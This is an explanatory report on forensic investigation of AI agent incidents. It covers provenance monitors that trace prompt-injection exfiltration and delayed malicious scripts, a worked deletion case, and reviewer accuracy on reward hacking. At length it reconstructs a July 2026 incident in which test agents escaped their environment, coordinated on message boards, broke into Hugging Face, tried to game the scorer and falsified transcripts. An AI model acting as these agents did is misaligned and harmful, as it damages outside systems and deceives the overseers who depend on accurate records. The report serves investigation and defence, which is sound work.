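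In one test, a web page with hidden instructions got a coding agent to send a file of user account details to an outside server. The monitor captured 521 events and merged them into 37, which showed the attack from the page to the transmission. Monitoring slowed three coding tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, though Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with the monitor and three times without.

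This approach can miss a job that runs after the agent has finished. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a harmful script and schedules it to run later. An hour later, the system's scheduler runs the script. The agent didn't start the scheduler, and an hour is far outside the time window, so the older monitor can't link the script's actions to the agent.

Bao and colleagues solve this by giving each exchange with the model a label that spreads through the system. When a labelled program writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any program that later opens or runs the file. In their test, the label led from the scheduled script's network connection back to the request that had produced the script. It also linked two sessions after an instruction saved by the first caused the second to run an unwanted command.

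Bao and colleagues' monitor slowed three tasks by 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7%, compared with 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% for AgentSight on the same machine. They call the links it produces definitive, but they haven't measured how often their method creates false links or misses real ones. A program that opens a labelled file gets the label even if nothing in the file affects what the program does next, so dependency explosion remains a risk. The method limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt and keeping a reference to the old one.

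In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) use a narrower monitor that follows only programs and ordinary files. With it, they reconstructed a chain of programs, connected through a file, that was missing from the application's own trace. The monitor slowed their test workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. It doesn't record prompts, so an investigator would need the transcript to learn what the agent had been asked to do. When a program ends, the monitor also links it to the program that started it, whether or not data passed between them. Cui and colleagues accept these extra links to keep track of short-lived programs.

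All three monitors have so far been shown to work only in laboratory tests, and an operator has to install them before anything goes wrong. They also record only what happens on the machine they run on. If an agent asks a cloud service to delete a folder, the machine's records can show which program contacted the service and when, but only the service can confirm the deletion.

### The four histories of the storage case

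The firm in the storage case has no such monitor and has lost the service log, but it can still narrow down what happened. Suppose its permission records show that only the agent's tokens and the engineer's account could delete the backup folder. Session records show that the engineer connected only at 10:50, through a workspace whose commands appear in the transcript. The transcript before 10:35 contains no command that starts a background job.

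Together, these records eliminate a colleague and an unrelated clean-up program. They don't strictly rule out a thief with a stolen token, but nothing points to one. Without a thief, the deletion must have happened between 10:35 and 10:55, and four candidate histories remain:

| Candidate history | Earliest time and the fact that fixes it | Latest time and the fact that fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| A: the agent, before the firm revoked its rights | 10:35: the transcript up to then contains no deletion | 10:40: the permission history records the revocation |
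| B: the agent, after the revocation, with a live token | 10:40: the permission history records the revocation | 10:54: the last token expired |
| C: the engineer, by hand | 10:50: the session records show the takeover | 10:55: the transcript resumes and contains no deletion |
| D: a background job that the agent had started, still running after the takeover | 10:50: the session records show the takeover | 10:54: the last token expired |

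B continues past 10:50 because no record shows that the takeover stopped the agent. If a background job deleted the folder before 10:50, the deletion counts as A or B, depending on when it happened. The boundaries come from different systems, so each may be off by a few seconds.

Only A fits a deletion before 10:40, and only B fits one between 10:40 and 10:50. B, C and D all fit a deletion between 10:50 and 10:54, and only C fits one in the last minute.

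The firm might therefore look for another record of when the folder disappeared. Suppose a colleague's laptop kept a synchronised copy of the folder and logged its removal at 10:44. The laptop could remove its copy only after the service had deleted the original, which would rule out C and D. A would still be possible, because the laptop may have taken several minutes to sync. If the laptop's log also showed that the folder was still on the service at 10:42, only B would be left.

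If the evidence instead showed that the deletion happened at 10:52, the firm could not tell from the time alone whether B, C or D was correct. A record of the credential would show whether the deletion used the engineer's account, as in C, or the agent's token, as in B and D. To tell B from D, the firm would need a record from the agent's machine of which program had contacted the storage service.

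## How much is missing, and how certain can a finding be?

The records in the storage case fit four possible histories, and the firm will want to know which is most likely. In other cases, an investigator may not know how much is missing from the records. Simple calculations help with both problems, but each depends on an assumption that may be false.

### Estimating what no record shows

A completeness estimate, such as Wijk and colleagues made for the Hugging Face transcripts, gives the share of relevant activity that the surviving records contain. The estimate is easiest to make when software numbers its log entries, because a jump from 4,017 to 4,020 means that two entries are missing. Casey (2002), in *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*, used such numbers to check a network log at Yale University. The log lost no entries in fifteen minutes early one morning, but in fifteen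 minutes that evening it lost 179,520 and kept 206,760. The entries were lost because a device that limited network traffic was also holding back the messages that carried the log. Numbering can't show how many events no program recorded.

Without numbering, an investigator can compare two records of the same activity. Ecologists count animals this way. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Suppose a transcript shows 80 file changes, a service log shows 60, and 48 appear in both. The transcript then contains 48 of the service log's 60 changes, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all the changes, the total is:

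80 × 60 / 48 = 100

The two records together show 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different changes, so about 8 of the estimated 100 are in neither. With numbers this small, the true total could be from 92 to about 108, even if chance is the only source of error.

The calculation assumes that appearing in one record does not make a change more likely to appear in the other. If both records miss the same kind of event, the estimate is too low. Suppose a background script made 50 more changes that neither record covers. The investigator would still count 80 changes in one record, 60 in the other and 48 in both, and would still estimate a total of 100, although the true total would be 150. Poor matching makes the estimate too high. If the investigator fails to match 8 of the 48 shared changes, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 120.

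The same comparison works for two people who search the same evidence. *Digital Investigation Techniques* (Lyle, Guttman and colleagues, 2022), a review for NIST, notes that two examiners may find different subsets of the relevant information, and that a search tool may be unable to find some data. If both examiners use such a tool, they will miss the same items, and their agreement will make the search look more complete than it was.

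### What an empty search can show

Suppose a firm searches 1,000 randomly chosen runs for unauthorised deletions and finds none. If a share *p* of all its runs contained one, the chance of drawing 1,000 runs without any would be (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the upper 95% bound on the rate is about 0.3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in more than 30 patients approximate this bound by dividing 3 by the number of patients.

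The 0.3% bound is valid only if the search recognises every deletion it comes across. If it catches only 80% of them, the firm has to divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it to 0.375%. At that rate, 50,000 runs could include almost 190 unauthorised deletions.

Neither bound covers activity that the search can't detect at all, such as a background job's deletions if the firm searches only transcripts.

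In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) found a similar problem in their own company's product, an agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch of tests. The shortcut would have put the share of faulty conversations below about 3%, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An AI model also read the conversations and noted a suspected bug in 125 of a larger set of 220, but the check did not use its notes. Correcting for missed cases would not have helped, because the check could catch almost none of these defects.

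Investigators can also claim too much when a search finds nothing. Casey (2025), in *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, criticises an examiner's statement that two people did not communicate, because the examiner knows only that the procedure found no communications. In the storage case, the firm can say that it found no deletion in the surviving transcript, but it can't conclude that the agent deleted nothing.

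An upper bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that a deliberately cautious bound may backfire in later calculations, and they recommend using all the available information. Suppose the firm had found one unauthorised deletion in 2,000 earlier runs of the same kind. Adding the 1,000 new runs gives one deletion in 3,000 runs, or about 0.03%, a tenth of the upper bound.

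### How accurately do AI models read transcripts?

Early tests of AI models as transcript reviewers gave poor results. *TRAIL* (2025) contains 148 agent transcripts in which people had marked the errors, and the best model at the time scored 11%. More recent tests use newer models and different tasks, and some results are much better.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could detect reward hacking, exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The best models classified more than 93% of about 5,000 samples correctly. Individual models wrongly flagged between 2.2% and 35.3% of clean samples.

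In transcripts where an agent had used tools over many turns, the four strongest models with complete results caught a share of hacks 24.7 to 28.4 percentage points lower than in the other samples. The tasks and the sources of the samples also differed, so length may not be the cause. One of the two multi-turn collections consists of artificially generated transcripts that engineers checked for realism, according to *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026). Quan and colleagues also used inexpensive models and excluded the longest transcripts, so their figures may not apply to the leading models or to very long runs.

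*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested length more directly, with transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Two of seven models were nearly perfect on short transcripts but barely better than chance on long ones, a decline that their scores on short transcripts did not predict. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of three AI reviewers that judged whether web agents had succeeded. The reviewers recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Ameur and colleagues did not repeat the analysis, and they caution that length alone may not explain the drop.

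Such differences matter when an investigator uses a reviewer's error rates to correct its count. The usual correction is the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a reviewer flags 10% of runs. In earlier tests, it caught 80% of real cases and wrongly flagged 5% of clean runs. The formula then gives a true rate of 5 / 75, or 6.7%. But if this agent's transcripts are longer than the test transcripts and the reviewer catches only 40% of real cases in them, the true rate is 5 / 35, or 14.3%, more than twice the first estimate.

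People can correct for this by reading a random sample. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 50 of 1,000 runs, and people then read 100 runs at random. They find two cases that the reviewer missed and one false alarm, so the reviewer's count was one too low in that sample. That scales to about 10 across all 1,000 runs, which gives a corrected estimate of 60. In simulations, Ameur and colleagues used a refined version of this method to estimate agents' success rates. Its bias stayed below 0.3 percentage points, while correcting with fixed error rates gave a bias of up to 24.5 points.

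The investigator should choose the sample size in advance. Someone who keeps checking until the answer looks decisive will be wrong too often. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after every run, all the intervals contained the true value in only 53.5% of their simulations. Random samples are better for estimating rates than for finding a single event, such as the loss of one folder.

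A reviewer's accuracy also depends on what it is given to read and what it is told to check. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in simulated customer service runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Some of these faults left the agent's final reply unchanged. A small model given only the customer's request and the reply flagged runs with these faults no more often than the same runs without them. When the same model was given every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 such faults and none of 100 clean runs. But it caught only 18% of cases where the agent had added an invented promise to its reply.

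Finding no false alarms in 100 clean runs also doesn't show that the false-alarm rate is zero. Mohammadi calculates that it could be as high as 3.6%, slightly more than the shortcut suggests because the calculation uses a two-sided interval. If 5% of runs were faulty, a false-alarm rate of 3.6% would mean that only 55% of the model's flags were correct.

Sometimes the transcript doesn't contain enough information for any reviewer to judge what happened. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a test in which a model looked for reward hacking in 40 transcripts without seeing records from the host machine or the scoring system. It missed 65% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs, which is worse than random guessing. The researchers also used the scoring program's source code and the record of the outcome to establish what had happened.

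### Weighing the candidate histories

Suppose in September the firm in the storage case finds a message the engineer sent to a colleague at 11:05 on 3 March. The engineer wrote that the backup folder was already gone when he or she took over, and neither had followed this up. The message fits some of the four histories better than others, and the firm can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the probability of each history should change.

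The investigator first gives each history a prior, which is its probability before considering the message. The next step is to estimate how likely the engineer would have been to send this message if each history were true. Multiplying the two numbers for each history, then dividing each product by the sum of all four, gives the new probabilities:

| History | Prior | Probability of the message | Product | New probability |
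|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: agent, before the revocation | 25% | 0.6 | 0.15 | 30% |
| B: agent, after the revocation | 25% | 0.6 | 0.15 | 30% |
| C: engineer, by hand | 25% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 10% |
| D: agent's background job, after the takeover | 25% | 0.6 | 0.15 | 30% |

Under C, an engineer who had deleted the folder could still have sent the message, either as a lie or without realising they had deleted it. Under D, the folder was still there at the takeover, but an engineer who first looked at 10:56 could honestly have believed it was already gone by then. An investigator who finds this less plausible might lower D's figure to 0.3, which would reduce D to 18% and raise C to 12%, with A and B at 35% each.

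The 0.2 is the probability of the message if the engineer deleted the folder. It is easy to confuse with the probability that the engineer deleted it, which is 10% in this example. The message also doesn't distinguish A from B, so it doesn't help show whether the agent still had permission.

The result depends on the priors. The next table divides whatever probability C doesn't have equally among the other three:

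| Prior for C | C after the message | A, B and D after the message, each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 32% |
| 25% | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 80% | 57% | 14% |

Equal priors depend on how the investigator divides up the possibilities, so they are not neutral. Three of the four histories involve the agent, so giving each history 25% gives the agent a prior of 75%. An investigator who started with two possibilities, the agent or the engineer, might give each 50%. C would then end at 25% on the same evidence.

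Bayes' rule also can't correct an incomplete list of histories. The four histories leave out a thief with a stolen token, which gives that possibility a prior of zero, and no later evidence can raise it. Another mistake is to count the same evidence twice. If the colleague repeated the engineer's claim in another message, treating the repetition as independent evidence would lower the probability of C from 10% to about 4%, although the firm would have learned nothing new.

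### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Graeme Horsman, a digital forensics researcher, has argued that investigators should stop trying to quantify uncertainty. *Digital evidence exceptionalism* (Biedermann and Kotsoglou, 2020) quotes his view that assigning a likelihood without data is "arguably arbitrary and therefore meaningless and unreliable." Nobody has data on how often engineers who delete a folder later say it was already gone, so his objection applies to the 0.2 and 0.6 in the storage case as well as to the priors.

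Biedermann and Kotsoglou reply that a probability measures a person's uncertainty and doesn't require statistics on past cases. Someone who gives C a probability of 10% is as uncertain about it as about drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. They should still justify the figure, record their reasons and test how much the conclusion changes with other figures. Using probabilities also exposes inconsistencies that words can hide. For example, an investigator who calls A, B and D each "probable," meaning more likely than not, has given them probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

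This reply helps with reporting the estimates, though it doesn't improve them. Suppose the firm can say only that the message is between 1.5 and 6 times as likely under the other histories as under C. With equal priors, the probability of C then falls to between 5% and 18%. Reporting that range avoids the false precision of a bare 10% and still shows that C has become less likely.

Biedermann and Kotsoglou also say that forensic experts should tell a court how probable the findings are under each hypothesis, but not how probable the hypotheses are. In the storage case, an expert could report that the message is three times as likely under A, B or D as under C. The firm still needs priors to decide what to do, and it can show how its conclusion depends on them.

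### Scales for stating certainty

Many readers of a forensic report find words easier to understand than probabilities. In 2002, Casey proposed a scale with standard wording for the certainty of digital evidence:

| Level | Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Contradicts known facts | Erroneous or incorrect |
| C1 | Highly questionable, for example because of missing entries or signs of tampering | Highly uncertain |
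| C2 | One source without protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain |
| C3 | Harder to tamper with, but too little for a firm conclusion, or with unexplained inconsistencies | Possible |
| C4 | Protected against tampering, or several independent unprotected sources that agree | Probable |
| C5 | Several independent, protected sources that agree, with small remaining uncertainties | Almost certain |
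| C6 | Tamper-proof and unquestionable | Certain |

Casey thought no digital evidence available at the time could reach C6. The engineer's message would be C2 if the firm could not rule out that someone had edited it later. If the log on a colleague's laptop independently showed that the folder was gone by 10:44, the two sources together could reach C4.

These levels describe the data, and an investigator can still draw a wrong conclusion from reliable data. Casey describes a harassment case involving two logs, both of which he rated C3. The first, a login record, suggested that the suspect had been connected for more than five days, including the time of one of the acts, but the system had failed to record the logout. The second showed that no programs had been running under the suspect's account at the time, and it implicated someone else.

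In the version of the scale that Casey presented in 2025, examiners judge how well the evidence fits each hypothesis. This brings the scale closer to Bayes' rule, and *Toward a unified methodology for preliminary digital evidence assessment* (AlBusaidi, Mat Kiah and Abdul Waha) proposes using the two together. For the storage case, a report could rate the engineer's message as C2 and separately state that it is about three times as likely under A, B or D as under C. The firm could use the rating to decide how far to trust the message, and the ratio to judge how much the message matters if it is genuine.

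## How was the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face reconstructed?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved in OpenAI's tests, and some of those are probably impossible. Many agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found a route to the internet, left each other notes on an improvised message board, and eventually attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board were among those 198.

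Three investigations reconstructed these events. Hugging Face and OpenAI each examined what happened on their own side. METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. Their investigation produced the report by Wijk and colleagues.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
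|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Unusual activity on its own systems | An internal alert on 19 July | An agreement with OpenAI on 29 July |
| Main records | About 17,600 actions from logs on an outside sandbox | Logs of its own systems, preserved files and transcripts | The agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts |
| Best evidence of | What the agents did to Hugging Face | What they did inside OpenAI | How they worked together and what reasons they gave |
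| Missing at first | Whose agents they were | Any link to Hugging Face | Most of the relevant transcripts |

### The view from Hugging Face

The outside sandbox was an environment for running code, rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal. The agents had broken into it and used it as a base. Hugging Face got a detailed record of the attack from their logs there, but could not tell from them which model was behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, left open whether it was a commercial model or one that anyone can download.

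Hugging Face used AI agents to read more than 17,000 recorded events, and estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The disclosure gives no error rate for this analysis.

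Hugging Face published a fuller timeline in late July. Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The summary covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the daily totals add up to 17,613. That figure counts only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher.

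### How the two companies connected their cases

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity around Artifactory, the internal service from which its agents fetched software packages. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. By then, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. This activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which had shut the agents out six days earlier.

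The responders preserved files from an account at another company, where the agents had been storing material. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face again. Three details matched:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.
- It had seen the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its investigation.
- It had also come across the same storage account.

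The credentials alone were weak evidence, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. OpenAI concluded from the match only that the two cases might be the same. The hostname pointed to OpenAI, but it was also consistent with an outsider having broken into that server. But the alert had already led OpenAI to its own evaluation runs, and the storage account linked those runs to the attack.

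On 21 July OpenAI publicly identified the agents as its own. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes this as the part of the account that Hugging Face could not fill in. A week later, Willison (2026) wrote in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that he was still waiting for OpenAI to explain how its agents had left their test environment.

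### Early signals that nobody connected

OpenAI had seen parts of this behaviour before the attack. Its agents had begun leaving each other messages during training runs in May, and staff noticed related activity at least three times:

| Date | What OpenAI staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, approximately | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report describes no response |
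| 27 June | ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that an intruder had gained administrator control of Artifactory, found after an outage | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |

On 8 July, agents set up a new message board on the rebuilt service. OpenAI explains that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the old board or understand its significance. The staff who handled the June alert had identified the old board, but the company failed to pass that information on to those leaders.

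OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It does not say how many similar alerts in those weeks proved harmless, so it is hard to judge how alarming each signal looked at the time. The June alert is the hardest to excuse because responders had already worked out what the agents were doing. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but METR and Redwood did not assess that estimate.

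Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when the switch to a new Artifactory service removed the earlier messages from the board. OpenAI had preserved the old service's storage, but Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical step between 26 June and 6 July.

### From one agent to about 700

Hugging Face's July timeline describes the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models" (quoted in skybrian, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*). A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

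The agents shared both the outside sandbox and the credentials they had stolen, so a log of commands and credentials could easily make them look like one attacker. OpenAI had a similar problem with its own logs. Until early July, many research workloads used the same credential for Artifactory, so Artifactory could not identify individual agents. OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads, but the new message board let any agent post under any name. One agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. On 13 July, 19 agents began to sign messages cryptographically, but only 429 of roughly 63,000 messages from the period have a valid signature.

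Wijk and colleagues therefore identified each message's author by finding the tool call that wrote it. This corrected some early mistakes. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but learned on their third visit to OpenAI that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many others. The fuller transcripts also made them more confident that each name usually belonged to a single agent.

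The figure of 700 agents depends on what counts as taking part. An AI classifier read the transcripts and included any agent that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly in support of the attack, such as searching for leaked credentials. Some of these agents may have joined only briefly. The figure does not mean that all 700 gained access to Hugging Face's production systems.

### How much of the activity did the transcripts contain?

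OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much these left out, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for each message's author in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the author for only three of those fifteen.

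OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found who had written six of them. It then drew 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of those. Because the search missed some matches, the investigators put the true share at roughly 30%. The larger sample was worth drawing because three matches out of 15 would fit a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%.

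For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and supplied all the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's location, 1,196 in total. These overlapped with the earlier set, and together the two sets held about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, an AI agent traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them. Wijk and colleagues believe that another six came from agents in the set, although the exact actions were missing. They conclude that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of it. Allowing for sampling error alone, 93 out of 100 is consistent with a true share between 86% and 97%.

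The estimate also covers only the board. OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for the board, and the investigators drew their sample from it, so an agent that joined the attack without using the board would be missing from both the transcripts and the sample. The investigators found messages elsewhere, including on an older board and in files on outside services, but their searches suggested that these places held a small minority of the relevant communication.

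Much of the missing activity was lost when container resets returned an agent's working environment to an earlier state. A reset erased the recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it, but left the agent's messages on the board. One agent found messages of its own that it did not remember sending.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Their initial calculation gave 7.5%, but they consider this too high, for reasons that OpenAI redacted. The losses were uneven, with the two largest waves of resets coming late on 10 July and early on 11 July, close to when agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server. The agents' attempts to tamper with their records may also have caused some of the resets, though the evidence for this is weak. The share of activity missing from the most important hours could therefore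 be much larger than 3% to 4%.

### Working out when each action happened

The transcripts recorded roughly when each run started and ended, but not when each action took place. To estimate these times, Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent had seen a timestamp, for example after asking its computer for the date. They then spaced the steps between two such moments evenly in time.

Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:20 at step 140. The method places step 120 at 10:10. But if a single tool call at step 105 took 15 of those 20 minutes, step 120 happened at about 10:17.

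To test the method, they hid a known time, estimated it from the times around it, and compared the two. They did this about 139,000 times:

| Measure | Error |
|---|---|
| Median | About 12 seconds |
| 90th percentile | About one minute |
| 99.8% of tests | Less than five minutes |
| Worst case | About nine hours |

The test overstates the method's accuracy. Known times tend to occur close together, so a time hidden for the test usually had other known times nearby, while many ordinary actions did not. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. For the ten where an agent had seen a clock, the reconstructed times were accurate to within seconds, but the estimates for the other ten were accurate only to within a few minutes.

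The investigators' times are good enough to place an action on the morning of 11 July, but often not to show which of two agents acted first. For example, at least three agents appear to have falsified part of their transcripts before the agent whose method became popular did. The investigators offer several explanations, including that their times are wrong. In another case, an agent seemed to have tampered with its transcript before the message board existed, but the investigators think they probably misdated or misread the event.

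### Falsified records and unreliable reviewers

The agents believed that a program would read their transcripts to check whether they had cheated. OpenAI had set up no such check, but the belief led the agents to look for ways to misrepresent their tool calls. At least 96 transcripts contain falsified tool calls.

The falsifications that the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise, because the recorded result did not match the command that had supposedly produced it. An agent's preparations also remained visible in its transcript. The count of 96 is a minimum, because the classifier missed some cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board, and a more careful falsification would have been harder to find.

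OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, which seems to conflict with Wijk and colleagues' finding of altered results in the transcripts themselves. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators, or if OpenAI meant only attempts to change earlier entries. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent had managed to rewrite its transcript afterwards.

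Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. One AI reviewer left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Small changes in the question could also alter the answer considerably. Earlier, looser searches suggested that around 50% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while a later, strict search found that at least 20% were.

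Some errors favoured the agents. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had.

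### Where the accounts disagree

The three accounts agree on the main events but differ on some details. According to Dubach, Hugging Face places the first recovered root-level command on the outside sandbox at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI gives 08:30 for the first code that agents ran there and 11:34 for the first confirmed root access. The earlier time is probably closer to the truth, because Hugging Face had logs from the sandbox itself and OpenAI's own timeline shows that agents were already sharing instructions for getting into it at 03:32.

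OpenAI also dates the first message on the new board to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the main board to about 23:00. They explain that the board's founder had discovered seven hours earlier that it could create entries there, and had made several test entries. OpenAI may have counted one of these as the first message.

The accounts agree much more closely on when an agent shared working Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI gives 09:41 on 10 July, and Wijk and colleagues give about 09:40. But OpenAI counts 14 credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two.

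The most important disagreement is about the agents' motive. In the passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI describes their aim similarly. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. An AI reviewer read the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. It found that 97 showed interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or other agents' past runs. It judged the scoring program to be the main motive for around 60% of the agents, and solutions or past runs for roughly 30%.

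Nobody checked these classifications in detail, and the two motives overlap. Hugging Face's logs could hardly have shown which motive an agent had, because it might download a private dataset for either reason. The agents' earlier actions support Wijk and colleagues' view. Between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack, most activity on the board was about ways to deceive the scorer or hide evidence from it.

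An experiment might have given stronger evidence, for instance by giving the same model full information about the scorer and seeing whether it still attacked. But around 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that METR and Redwood could not query. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either.

### How independent was the investigation?

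OpenAI had considerable control over the outside investigation. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the break-in at OpenAI itself on 19 July. The agreement covered seven questions about the agents and their behaviour. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. It also excluded some questions METR had proposed for such investigations a day earlier, such as whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The report by Wijk and colleagues therefore can't independently confirm OpenAI's account of the missed signals.

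Time was also short. The original plan allowed two days at OpenAI's offices, and the investigators eventually had six, over three visits. On 3 August they asked for broader data but offered to continue without it. OpenAI chose to continue because collecting the data would have taken much longer. It reversed that decision after its own check confirmed that the investigators had only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators learned about the successful falsifications on the third visit, so a report based on the first two would have missed one of the main findings.

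OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. The investigators' private report quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish thirty word for word, and they paraphrased some of the others. To address concerns about such cuts, they state at the start of the published report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. Readers still have to take some results on trust, including the estimate of what the resets erased.

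METR accepted no payment from OpenAI, but did accept free use of its models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues also knew that a difficult experience might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and they disclose that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They nevertheless stand by their conclusions. They point out that OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered their questions and invited them back twice, and they consider the investigation a good precedent.

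The additional visits support that defence, since OpenAI provided data that made the findings more serious. But nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the message tracing or search the transcripts for other falsifications. Hugging Face's records are the only main records from outside OpenAI. They provide an independent check on what the agents did and when, but not on how many agents there were or why they acted.

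## What was the agent permitted to do when it acted?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face plainly had no right to be there. Most agents that cause damage do have some access, because someone gave it to them for their work. An investigator then has to establish the agent's permission state, meaning everything it was able and allowed to do at the moment it acted. Three things can differ at that moment:

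- Policy is what the organisation's rules allowed.
- Enforcement is what the systems would actually accept.
- Intent is what the person who set the task meant to authorise.

A manager might ask an agent to refund a customer's £40 delivery charge. The company's rules let agents refund up to £100, but the payment service accepts up to £1,000 because nobody has lowered its limit. A £90 refund would exceed the manager's request but follow the rules, while a £400 refund would exceed the request and break the rules. The payment service would log either one as authorised.

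Policy, enforcement and intent each need their own evidence. Dated copies of the rules show what the policy was, while settings, tokens and access decisions show what was enforced. To establish intent, an investigator needs the original instruction and whatever people wrote or said about it. A line in the agent's prompt such as "never delete anything" is evidence of policy or intent, but it doesn't enforce anything, because the model may not follow it and the service that carries out the deletion never receives it.

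### Rebuilding past permissions

Today's settings show only what the agent can do now, and its rights may have changed without anyone editing its own entry. For example, an agent might have been an editor since January, but editors could not delete files until an administrator gave them that right on 10 March. Anyone who looks the agent up in April will find an editor with delete rights, and might wrongly assume that it also had them on 3 March.

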